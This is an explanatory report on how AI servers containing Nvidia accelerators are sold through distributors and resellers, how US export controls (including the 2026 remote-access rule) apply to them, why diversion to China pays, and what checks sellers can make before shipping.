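# How AI servers are sold through resellers and diverted past export controls

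## AI servers, the companies that sell them, and the export rules

An AI server is a computer sold with accelerators installed, commonly eight. An accelerator is a processor built for AI computation, such as the H100, H200 or B200 graphics processing unit (GPU) from the American company Nvidia. Developers use these servers to train and run large AI models. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, arguing that they help the Chinese military design weapons and process intelligence.

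The restrictions depend on which country the server goes to and who will use it there. The company that places the order may be in another country and may not be the user. It may be a distributor selling to a reseller in a second country, which has, or claims to have, a customer in a third. The manufacturer and the US government then rely on what the companies in between tell them about the final destination and user. If one of those companies lies, the server can reach an undeclared country or user without the licence it needs, which the trade calls diversion.

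*Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reports that Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, while a senior official there said that chips delivered to the country made up less than 1% of the company's revenue. An invoice address is therefore a poor guide to where a server is, but the gap is not evidence of smuggling, since a multinational may well buy through a Singapore office for data centres elsewhere. By 3 March 2025, Singapore's police had arrested several people, whom they accused of misleading server suppliers about the real end users of Dell and Supermicro machines. Those servers had gone on to Malaysia, but the law minister, K Shanmugam, could not say whether they stayed there, and the investigation was still open.

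### The machine

The accelerators in an eight-GPU server share one large circuit board, with fast links between them so that they can work on a single problem. Nvidia supplies that board more or less complete. The server manufacturer adds two ordinary processors, memory, storage, network cards, power supplies and cooling, and puts everything in a steel chassis under its own name. Nvidia's own version with H100s, the DGX H100, weighs about 130 kg and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts; machines with B200s draw around 14 kilowatts. Buyers negotiate prices privately, but servers of these generations cost roughly $250,000 to $500,000. Two people with a pallet jack can move one, but few offices have the power or cooling to run it.

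Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a full-rack system, fills a cabinet with 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors, connected so that software can treat them almost as one machine. It weighs well over a tonne, draws roughly 120 kilowatts, needs liquid cooling and costs about three million dollars.

Press reports confuse servers with the cabinets that hold them, mostly because of the word "rack". A rack is the cabinet, but engineers also call a single chassis that slides into one a "rack server", which is easily shortened to "rack". A news story about a hundred racks might therefore mean 800 accelerators (a hundred eight-GPU servers), 7,200 (a hundred 72-GPU cabinets), or some number in between if each cabinet holds several eight-GPU servers. If the story gives the price or the accelerator model, that usually shows which is meant.

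### Who handles it on the way

Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. According to Gao and Hawkins, Nvidia relies on companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise to build most of the servers that contain the chips, and these companies sell to data-centre operators either directly or through intermediaries.

Distributors and resellers both buy servers to sell them on. A distributor has the manufacturer's authorisation to do this, and sells to resellers or end users. A reseller may have no agreement with the manufacturer, and may never have dealt with it at all. A freight forwarder books the transport and handles the customs paperwork but does not own the goods. A data-centre operator supplies the building, power and cooling. It may own the servers, house them for someone else, or rent out their computing power by the hour. The end user is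 the party that will operate the server, and may or may not be the data-centre operator.

Export forms list the same companies by their role in each transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, distinguishes the purchaser, the intermediate consignee, the ultimate consignee and the end user. A consignee is a party that takes delivery. An honest reseller is a purchaser and perhaps an intermediate consignee. The problem arises when a reseller is listed as the end user, because nobody then asks who will receive the servers next.

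### Why a server counts as a chip

Every item on the US control list has an Export Control Classification Number. Number 3A090 covers AI chips. According to Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules, Export Controls For Advanced Computing* (2023), 3A090.a covers the most powerful data-centre chips, and 3A090.b covers weaker ones that are still good enough for training large AI systems. Number 4A090.a covers computers that contain a 3A090.a chip.

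The third number, 5A992.z, is the one most likely to appear in shipping documents, and its meaning is the least obvious. Category 5 includes equipment with encryption functions, which nearly every modern server has, and 5A992 covers ordinary commercial hardware that ships with few restrictions. The suffix z marks exceptions, which are items that belong in another category by their general function but reach the limits for advanced chips or computers. An AI server's classification can therefore differ from an office file server's by only that letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), its advice to sellers, gives servers under 5A992.z as an example.

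Export controls cover servers as well as loose chips because otherwise anyone could avoid the licence requirement by installing the chips in a server first. The same reasoning applies to servers made abroad, whatever the manufacturer's nationality. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under this rule, a controlled chip from a Taiwanese plant stays controlled even when built into a foreign-made board or server.

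Nor does the control lapse after the first sale. US rules deal with three kinds of movement:

- An export sends the item out of the United States, say from California to Singapore.
- A re-export sends it from one foreign country to another, say from Singapore to Malaysia.
- An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. The server may simply go to a different company in Kuala Lumpur, across no border and past no customs officer.

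Each step can require its own licence, and whoever makes the transfer must get it, whether or not they are American. This is the part of the law that matters most for a reseller in Southeast Asia. It also covers the step that US officials are least able to observe.

### Which destinations need a licence

BIS has revised its controls several times. The original controls of October 2022 targeted China and covered a chip only if it had both high performance and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions with slower links for Chinese buyers. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed criterion and added a limit on performance density (performance relative to chip area) so that buyers could not assemble the same computing power from a larger number of small chips.

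The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to more destinations. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) lists them, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. The list comes from country groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (US arms embargoes, including those on China, Russia and Iran) in the export regulations, except for a number of close partners in groups A:5 and A:6. For US export purposes, China includes Hong Kong, while Macau is named separately in the rules.

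The same rule added a second test, under which a company needs a licence anywhere in the world if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in a D:5 country or Macau. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as a Chinese buyer. This is why sellers care so much about who owns a customer, and why customers trying to evade the controls hide their ownership.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide under a system of country tiers. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025), this returned the controls to where they had been in December 2024. Licences were then required only for about 40 countries and for buyers covered by the headquarters test. Singapore,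 Malaysia and Thailand were not among the 40, so a seller could ship AI servers to a locally owned company there without applying for a licence, and no official reviewed the buyer beforehand.

That changed on 19 November 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This interim final rule (binding at once, with public comments to follow) formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule and adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers their risk of diversion higher than normal. Buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller reports the transactions monthly.

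Law firms disagree slightly about the list. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) includes the United Arab Emirates as a further new requirement, with an exception for preapproved entities, whereas BIS's summary lists only the five. The Emirates had been on the list since 2023, so a server going there needs a licence or an exception on either reading.

The position since 19 November 2026 is roughly this:

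| Destination or buyer | Licence needed? | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|---|
| China or Macau, exported from the US, chip no better than an H200 or its equivalents | Yes | Case by case, if the exporter makes the required certifications |
| Any other shipment to China, Macau or another D:5 country | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Company with headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever it operates | Yes | Presumption of denial outside those countries |
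| Remaining D:1 and D:4 countries on the list | Yes | Presumption of approval under the 2023 rule |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, except for US-owned buyers | Case by case |
| Most other countries, such as Japan or Germany | Not on account of the destination | Not applicable |

"Presumption of denial" means that BIS will refuse an application unless the applicant persuades it to approve. In practice, sellers treat it as a ban.

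### The H200 exception

The top row of the table dates from 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect. It sets two ceilings. The chip's memory bandwidth must stay below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and its total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 manages about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations, so:

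$$\text{TPP} \approx 1{,}980 \times 8 \approx 15{,}800$$

Its bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it passes both tests. AMD's competing MI325X, at about 20,900, only just passes. The B200 fails both, at around 36,000 and 8,000 gigabytes per second.

Even when a chip is under the ceilings, the exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. The recipient must screen its own customers. Before export, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test samples from each shipment in that country. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips must first enter the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff.

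The policy covers only "exports from the United States", a limit that is crucial for resellers. A re-export of H200 servers from Malaysia to China still faces a presumption of denial, as does a transfer between two companies inside China or a sale of H200s to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Jakarta. The policy cannot make a server lawful in China if it has already been exported through resellers.

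The exception has had little effect so far. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers had been approved but deliveries were negligible. Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on 17 November but gave no reason and did not say whether it was permanent (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). By then, Beijing had also restricted imports of the H200.

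The same article repeats a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Dividing the $2.4 billion sales figure by 600,000 gives $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of an H200's price, so either most of that stock belongs in another quarter's accounts or one of the numbers is wrong.

The rules still bar every chip above the ceilings. These are the newest chips, which Chinese developers most want, namely Nvidia's Blackwell B200 and B300 and the Rubin family that follows them. Nvidia lobbied for permission to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the Trump administration never gave it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Older chips such as the H100 fall under the ceilings but still need a licence for each export.

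### Diversion and remote rental

A Chinese company that cannot buy a server can try to rent one. The server stays at the location declared in its export papers, such as a data centre in Malaysia, and the customer in China logs in over the internet. In diversion, by contrast, the hardware itself ends up with an undeclared user or in an undeclared country. This difference matters when tracing servers, because an inspector who visits the data centre in a rental case will find all the expected serial numbers there.

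Whether large-scale rental was lawful before November 2026 is disputed. BIS had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and adds that BIS had pressed Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), data centres across Southeast Asia grew on the understanding that the regulations did not cover rental.

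The new rule requires a licence where the supplier knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or another D:5 country. "Knowledge" has a broader meaning in law than in everyday use. The threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips would fill about 94 eight-GPU servers. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

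BIS also says that some of this was never allowed. The 2023 rule restricted shipments "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, and BIS now says that the phrase always covered data centres where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable, which seems fair given the earlier advice. BIS has a stronger argument that the phrase also covered servers the Chinese company purchased, directly or through someone else. On that reading, a reseller who buys servers for a Chinese firm and conceals the fact has broken the rule even if the machines never leave Malaysia.

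## How a finished server reaches a reseller

Most AI servers reach their users lawfully, and an ordinary sale shows how much a manufacturer can know about the buyer. Suppose a German engineering company wants ten eight-GPU servers with Nvidia's B300 accelerators for its own data centre. It asks a local reseller, which buys from a distributor, which buys from Supermicro. Germany is not on the list of countries that require a licence, so BIS does not review the sale. The terms and procedures in this hypothetical order are those of real companies.

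### From quotation to warranty

The reseller first has to find out what to quote for. Besides the GPUs, the customer must choose processors, memory, network cards and a type of cooling that its building can support. Supermicro's staff often work out the configuration with the reseller and the end customer's engineers, according to the company's annual report for the year to June 2025 (*Form 10-K*, 2025). Supermicro then knows early who the customer is and probably something about the site, but it may know neither if the reseller just wants a price for a standard model.

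The manufacturer may also learn the customer's name if the reseller asks for a discount. Manufacturers offer special prices for particular deals and do not want the reseller to sell the discounted goods to someone else. Ingram Micro, a large distributor, covers such deals in its *Sales Terms and Conditions* (2024) for resellers in Hong Kong. The manufacturer can limit the sale to named end users and demand copies of their orders, invoices and shipping papers. A reseller that breaks these conditions may have to repay the discount. The terms apply to IT products in general, and an advanced AI server would need a US licence to go to Hong Kong. Still, these terms, which exist to protect the manufacturer's prices, give it better evidence of the end user than most export clauses do.

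Next, Supermicro needs the GPUs. Nvidia has more demand than it can meet, so it allocates its output among manufacturers and, for large orders, may want to know the final customer. It publishes little about how it decides, and one of the few public descriptions comes from a criminal case in Taiwan. Prosecutors there allege that a buyer asked an Nvidia manager for an allocation, although Supermicro was to build and sell the servers. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* reports that, according to the indictment, the buyer had got itself onto Nvidia's list of approved companies. Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary also required checks by its own staff and Nvidia's, including an in-person visit for eight servers or more. If the application is truthful, Nvidia can therefore know the name of an end user it never invoices.

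The German order now produces three purchase orders, one for each sale in the chain. Supermicro's *Standard Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) give its customer, the distributor, 30 days from the invoice to pay, once Supermicro has approved the distributor's credit. Supermicro asks some customers to pay before delivery and gives others more than 30 days. Ingram Micro expects payment before delivery unless it has agreed otherwise. At recent US prices the ten servers cost about $5.5 million, so a small reseller may need payment from its own customer before it can order.

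Credit checks can turn up facts that matter for export control. Ingram Micro can ask resellers for financial information, and resellers that buy on credit must report material changes in their ownership. Such a report could reveal a new Chinese parent company, which would bring the reseller under the headquarters test. But the credit department is checking whether the reseller will pay, so it has little reason to investigate an unfamiliar company that pays the full price in advance.

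Supermicro builds most of its systems in San Jose, California, and others in Taiwan, the Netherlands and Malaysia. During assembly, it records the serial numbers of each server and its main parts against the order. The company knows what each server contains and where it is until it leaves the factory.

Supermicro can lose track of the servers soon afterwards. Under its standard "ex works" terms, the buyer owns the goods once Supermicro makes them available to the carrier at its factory. Supermicro has the German data centre's address if it has agreed to deliver there, but if the carrier takes the servers to the distributor's warehouse, Supermicro may have no later address. It can usually count the sale as revenue when it ships to the distributor or when the distributor takes delivery, without waiting for the distributor to find a customer or knowing who that customer is.

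The seller has a few more rights until it is paid. Supermicro keeps a security interest in the goods until the buyer pays. Ingram Micro owns the goods until the reseller has settled its whole account. Until then, Ingram Micro can ask which goods the reseller has sold, and if the reseller breaks the terms, it can enter the premises to inspect the goods or take them back. These rights protect the debt and largely end with payment, so a distributor may have less power to find a server after the reseller has paid for it.

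Installation gives the manufacturer another chance to see the site. Supermicro sells installation as a service, and for large liquid-cooled systems it will do everything from the design to the final tests. But a reseller's own technicians can install ten air-cooled servers, and Supermicro may hear nothing about it. Even when Supermicro's engineers do the work, they can confirm only that the servers were at the site during the installation.

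Supermicro also gives end users a limited warranty of 15 to 39 months, depending on the product. When a customer registers a server or makes a claim, the manufacturer can compare the name and address with those on the order. If the customer does neither, the manufacturer may have no contact with it, but this is weak evidence of diversion because a lawful owner may keep its own spare parts or pay another company for repairs.

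The manufacturer can also check with customers after a sale. Gao and Hawkins cite a December 2024 report in The Information that Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to audit customers in Southeast Asia to confirm that they still had their servers. The request suggests that sales records alone could not show where the servers were.

### Four sales routes

The German company bought through a distributor. It could also have gone directly to Supermicro, hired a system integrator (a company that combines servers, storage, networking and software into a working system), or looked for used machines. The manufacturer's knowledge differs a good deal between these routes:

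| Route | Who buys from the manufacturer | What the manufacturer usually knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sale | The end user or data-centre operator | The buyer, the delivery address and often the site | Whether the buyer later moves or sells the servers |
| Authorised distributor | The distributor | The distributor, and the end user of a specially priced or directly delivered order | Who buys servers that the distributor holds in stock |
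| System integrator | The integrator | The integrator and the configuration it ordered | Where the finished system goes |
| Secondary market | Nobody, since another owner is selling | The first buyer and the original specification | Who owns the server now, and where it is |

Supermicro's direct sales staff concentrate on large cloud companies, other big businesses and firms that resell its equipment under their own brands. In fiscal 2025 it had more than 1,000 customers, four of which each accounted for at least 10% of sales. It can justify the effort of getting to know customers of that size well. It also reached thousands more end users over three years through distributors and other intermediaries. These are harder to check because there are many of them and most of their contracts are with a company other than Supermicro.

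A system integrator often knows more about the final site than the manufacturer does, because it has to make the equipment work there. It also has its own export duties, because its sale to the customer can be an in-country transfer. The *Export Compliance Policy* of Uvation, a hardware reseller, also counts taking controlled products out of storage to build a finished system as an in-country transfer. An integrator may therefore need to check the export rules when it builds a server and again when it sells it, even if the server stays in the same city.

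The secondary market exists because companies replace old servers, cancel projects or go bankrupt. Brokers buy the equipment, test it and resell it, usually without a contract with the manufacturer. This trade is legitimate, and a university looking for cheap H100s could sensibly buy there. But after two or three sales, the manufacturer's records may still show only the first buyer. To find the current owner, an investigator has to ask each seller in turn, and one missing invoice may end the search.

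### Who is bound by the contract

US export rules apply to a server whoever owns it, but a promise in a sales contract generally binds only the company that made the promise. Under the general export clause in Supermicro's standard terms, the buyer agrees not to use or transfer the goods unlawfully and to sign export documents on request. The terms do not require the buyer to keep the servers or name the end user. They date from December 2020, almost two years before the US government restricted AI server exports. Supermicro can impose stricter conditions on an order, as its Taiwanese subsidiary did. Without them, a distributor can resell the servers to anyone the law allows.

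Ingram Micro restricts its resellers more tightly. Without written permission, they may sell only in the agreed territory and only to end users buying for their own use. They also may not knowingly supply anyone who intends to resell the goods elsewhere. If a reseller breaks these terms, Ingram Micro can stop supplying it. But the reseller's customer has made no such promise to Ingram Micro. If the customer poses as an end user and then sells the server abroad, Ingram Micro may have no contractual claim against it, and the reseller can say it was deceived.

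A certificate written specifically for Nvidia GPUs has a similar limit. xByte Technologies, a Florida hardware seller, has customers sign its *Export Compliance Certification & End-Use Statement* (2026), in which they promise not to send the products to mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, even indirectly. They must keep records of where the products go, produce them if xByte asks, and report possible violations. Lawful resale is allowed, and xByte lists end-use statements among the examples of records to keep, so it presumably expects some customers to collect them from their own buyers. But the certificate does not require customers to obtain the same promises from those buyers. Despite its title, it has space only for the signing customer's details, not for the end user's name, the installation address or any serial numbers.

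Other sellers leave much of the compliance work to the customer. Arrow Electronics' *Terms and Conditions of Export* make the customer responsible for obtaining permission for any re-export or transfer. The *Export Control Policy* of Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, requires the customer to obtain any licence needed for the export and to answer the company's requests for information about the sale. ASUS's *Export Control and Sanctions Compliance Appendix* includes an end-user and end-use certificate for the purchaser. The *Terms of Sale* for Nvidia's online marketplace allow the company to monitor where customers are buying from but do not oblige it to.

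Sellers can reserve the right to stop an order before it ships. The *Terms and Conditions of Sale and Limited Warranty* of ABMX, a server seller, let the company hold or cancel an order while it checks the end user, even if the customer has paid and the delivery address is in the United States. The same applies to repairs and replacements. This seems more useful than another promise from the buyer, because ABMX can act on a suspicion while it still has the goods.

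A manufacturer can also still have legal duties after it loses practical control of a server. Supermicro's *Export Controls Statement* reminds employees that the company needs a licence for restricted exports that it facilitates through resellers or distributors. Supermicro still has that duty after selling to a distributor, but it may have no right to see the distributor's sales records.

### The price in China

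A reseller that diverts a server can earn far more than it would on a lawful sale. Reporting for Reuters on 30 April 2026, Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) put the price of an eight-GPU B300 server in China at about 7 million yuan, or just over $1 million. The US price was about $550,000. In late 2025 the two prices had been much closer. Converting both Chinese prices at the exchange rate in the article gives:

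| | Late 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US price | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| Chinese price | $586,000 (4 million yuan) | $1,025,000 (7 million yuan) |
| Difference | $86,000 | $475,000 |
| Difference as a share of the US price | 17% | 86% |

These figures come from anonymous industry sources, and only two of the four gave US prices. The article does not specify whether the Chinese price includes tax and delivery. A later price of about $1.1 million, reported in TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, supports the same conclusion. The late-2025 price difference looks small for an illegal trade that has to pay several companies, so either the early participants accepted modest profits or the estimates are rough.

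The April difference leaves room for heavy losses. Suppose a reseller pays the US price, receives the Chinese price for each server that arrives, and loses a fraction *p* of them to seizure. It breaks even when

$$(1-p) \times 1{,}025{,}000 = 550{,}000$$

which gives *p* ≈ 0.46. It could lose nearly half the servers before losing money, compared with about 15% at the late-2025 prices. This leaves out transport, payments to intermediaries and the risk of prison, so the real limit is lower. Still, the occasional seizure would not make the business unprofitable.

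Lawful sales bring in much less. Supermicro (2026) reported a gross margin (revenue minus the cost of the goods, as a share of revenue) of 6.3% for the quarter to December 2025 and 17.5% two quarters later, which was unusually high by its recent standards. On a $550,000 server, those margins come to about $35,000 and $96,000. They cover all of Supermicro's products, and a reseller's margin may be quite different, but the April price difference is five to fourteen times those amounts. Intermediaries would have to share it, but even a small share could exceed the profit on a lawful sale.

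Enforcement helped to push up the price. Sources told Pan and colleagues that supplies had dried up after US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, in March 2026. Chinese companies also wanted more computing power, so the price rise is an unreliable measure of how well the crackdown worked. But if enforcement deters some resellers while demand remains strong, those willing to take the higher risk can charge more.

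Buyers pay this price even though Nvidia refuses to support or service diverted systems. Some companies rent instead, for as much as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. If that is the rent for one server, an owner who paid 7 million yuan would need about 37 months to recover the purchase price, not counting electricity. That is a long time because new models soon overtake the hardware. A buyer at this price probably needs the computing power badly or expects rents to rise further.

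### What sales staff gain from a large order

Someone at the manufacturer or distributor still has to accept the reseller's order, and may gain from doing so. Companies rarely publish the commissions of ordinary sales staff, but listed US companies must disclose how they pay their top executives. Supermicro discloses in unusual detail the bonus formula for Don Clegg, its head of worldwide sales in fiscal 2025.

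The formula gave Clegg points, each worth $46,667, or 10% of his salary. None of its numerical targets concerned export compliance. Revenue had risen by 47%, which the company multiplied by four to give him 1.88 points, or about $88,000. Two measures of new customers earned him 2.10 points, or $98,000. With 2 points from the chief executive's assessment, his bonus came to about $279,000, half of it in shares to be received over four years.

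One target, a reduction in slow-moving inventory, counted as heavily as revenue growth. Although Clegg earned nothing from it in fiscal 2025, the target gave a sales chief a reason to ship stock promptly, because an order held up by a long investigation can leave expensive servers in the warehouse.

The amount at stake on any one order was small, however. Revenue the year before had been $15 billion, so an extra $100 million would have added

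$$4 \times \frac{0.1}{15} \times \$46{,}667 \approx \$1{,}240$$

to Clegg's bonus. Even a customer worth $1 billion would have added only about $12,000. It is hard to believe that this alone would persuade an executive on his salary to approve a suspicious sale. A salesperson who earns commission on individual orders could have much more to gain. At a hypothetical rate of a tenth of one percent, an order for 100 servers at $550,000 each would pay $55,000.

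Revenue mattered more to Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang. He took a salary of one dollar, and in 2023 the company granted him options on up to five million shares in five equal parts. To receive each part, he had to reach both a revenue goal and a share-price goal. At the end of June 2025, when the shares traded $4.01 above the price he would pay for them, one part was worth about $4 million on paper. David Weigand was both chief financial officer and chief compliance officer that year, and his bonus formula also rewarded revenue growth and a higher share price. Most of his bonus points came from Liang's assessment of him, which could have taken compliance into account.

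Distributors and resellers have their own reasons to seek large orders. Supermicro contributes to its sales partners' marketing costs, and Ingram Micro can pass on marketing money and rebates from manufacturers to its resellers. Suppliers also don't want to lose a reseller that brings in a lot of business. The Wire China's investigation of Supermicro attributes one in every 20 dollars that the company earned from 2024 to 2025 to a single alleged front company. If Supermicro refused a customer of that size, it would have to replace the lost revenue with other sales, even though it is growing fast. Its revenue rose from $22 billion to $39 billion in a year, according to its *Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

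These incentives do not prove that anyone knowingly approved a sale of servers bound for China. On 20 August 2026, Supermicro (2026) announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged diversion scheme. US prosecutors had not charged the company. Supermicro had dismissed or otherwise disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. The announcement does not identify the rules they broke or say whether the sales under investigation had affected their pay.

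## What a seller can check before shipping

Before shipping, a seller can check whether the customer's account of itself is plausible, though it cannot know where the server will be in six months. The main official list of checks is the guidance the Bureau of Industry and Security issued on 13 May 2025, the day after it shelved the AI Diffusion Rule. Where a sale needed no licence, the seller's own checks were often the only ones. According to Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025), the Trump administration was threatening more enforcement to get companies to adopt stricter voluntary checks.

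### Red flags and due diligence

BIS listed eleven red flags (facts that oblige a seller to inquire further before shipping) and seven due diligence actions. The actions are mainly for new customers and cloud providers, especially outside country group A:1, which consists mostly of US allies. Grouped by what they test, the flags and actions are:

| What they test | Red flags | Due diligence actions |
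|---|---|---|
| The company | It received no advanced chips or servers before October 2022. It has little or no web presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language. | Check when it was incorporated, and whether that was after October 2022. |
| Its owners | The seller cannot establish where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, or the customer will not say. | Trace the ownership to see whether the parent is in China, Macau or another D:5 country. |
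| The address | The delivery or installation address is unknown. The only address is a home, and the order is too large for personal use. The address matches or resembles that of a party on a US restricted list. The end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company. The purchaser is in a country that requires a licence. | No separate action, but the end-user certification covers addresses. |
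| The order | The customer's purchases rose sharply after October 2022. The consignee is in a business that has no need for many AI chips, such as freight forwarding. | Compare the order with the customer's line of business. Tell the customer which destinations need a licence. Obtain an end-user certification. |
| The data centre | It cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space. A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users have their headquarters outside China. | Get written confirmation from the data centre, preferably backed by a visit or an independent auditor. Look harder at sites that can run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers. |

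One of the eleven flags covers both an unknown installation address and an unknown parent company, so it appears in two rows.

BIS does not rank the flags, and some are much stronger evidence than others. A company that someone set up in 2024 to buy for China will have no purchases from before October 2022. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and many honest companies that rent out AI computing power began buying after that too. Suppose that one new customer in 20 is a front, and that the flag applies to 95% of fronts and 60% of honest newcomers. The chance that a flagged customer is a front is then

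$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.60} \approx 8\%$$

which is barely higher than the 5% the seller started with. Now suppose that half of the fronts, but only 3% of honest newcomers, name a data centre that cannot confirm its power supply. The same calculation gives 47%. These percentages are invented, but the difference is real enough. A seller that gives every flag the same weight will either turn away honest start-ups or get used to ignoring the list.

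Some of the flags also depend on information the seller may not have. Arnold & Porter point out that a company has to monitor its transactions to notice a sharp rise in a customer's purchases. A manufacturer can do that for its own sales, but a small reseller has to rely on customers to report what they bought elsewhere.

None of the eleven flags concerns payment. The 2025 guidance supplements an older, general list in the export regulations, which does include a customer who offers cash for an expensive item that buyers would normally finance. A credit check tends to miss such customers.

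Skipping the checks in the guidance does not in itself break the law. But A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* (2025) warns that BIS could treat the omission as deliberate avoidance of the facts, and therefore as "reason to know" that a violation was about to occur. The export regulations count "reason to know" as knowledge, so BIS could treat a seller that skipped the checks as having known about the violation.

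### What BIS has added since

BIS does not appear to have rewritten the list of flags, but it has added to its advice and made part of it compulsory. On 31 May 2026, it confirmed that the headquarters test was still in force. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had left the industry unsure what still applied. Holland & Knight (2026) advised resellers and exporters to investigate the corporate structure of customers and end users. Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that sellers should screen the customer's affiliates and keep the records for at least five years.

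The rule of 19 November 2026 went further by requiring a seller supplying a foreign data centre to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China or another D:5 country owns or controls them directly or indirectly. The January policy on licensed chip sales to China, as published in the Federal Register, already required the recipient to screen for and prevent unauthorised remote access.

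Legal commentaries differ slightly on what happens when a data centre gives an incomplete answer. Holland & Knight write that BIS will presume the seller knew of a prohibited use if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information. National Law Review calls the refusal a red flag that the seller must resolve before proceeding. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) combines the two, applying the presumption unless the seller resolves the red flag. In practice, under all three readings, the seller should stop the order until it has an answer.

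The seller may also have to check who the data centre's customers are working for. Suppose a Singaporean company rents the servers and uses them to train a model for a company in Shenzhen. Katten reads the rule as covering this arrangement, even though the company named on the rental contract is Singaporean. One critical commentary in National Law Review describes the new duty as knowing your customer's customer.

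If the sale needs no licence, the seller must still warn the recipient in writing about later changes of use. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the notice must cover the 12 million TPP limit on rental to Chinese and other D:5 companies and the requirement that anyone who exceeds it get a licence. The notice doesn't stop anyone from exceeding the limit, but it makes it hard for them to claim they didn't know about it.

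The same rule made one of the 2025 red flags out of date. In it, BIS warned sellers about purchasers in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which do not include the five countries that the rule added. BIS will now review most sales to those five in advance, but a seller shipping to Japan or Germany still has to rely largely on its own checks.

### What an end-user statement contains

An end-user statement is a signed declaration of who will use the goods, where and for what. BIS suggests that sellers ask for:

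- the customer's name, address, contact details, website, line of business and role in the sale
- what the customer will do with the servers, such as use them, keep them in stock, resell them to a named company or rent out their computing power
- the end user's name and address, if the customer is not the end user
- the delivery and installation addresses
- the headquarters of the customer and the end user, or of their ultimate parents
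- a list of the items with their export control numbers
- a promise to follow the US export regulations and pass the same requirements on to later buyers
- from a cloud provider, a statement that it is not giving companies with headquarters in China or another D:5 country access to advanced chips for training AI models
- the name, title, contact details and signature of the person making the declaration, with the date.

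New customers should supply a copy of their business licence too. This is considerably more than xByte's certificate asks for.

A signature adds little on its own, because the signer's honesty is in question. A front company that intends to break the export rules will readily sign a promise to obey them. If it has invented an end user, it can also invent a suitable address and line of business, so the form looks complete.

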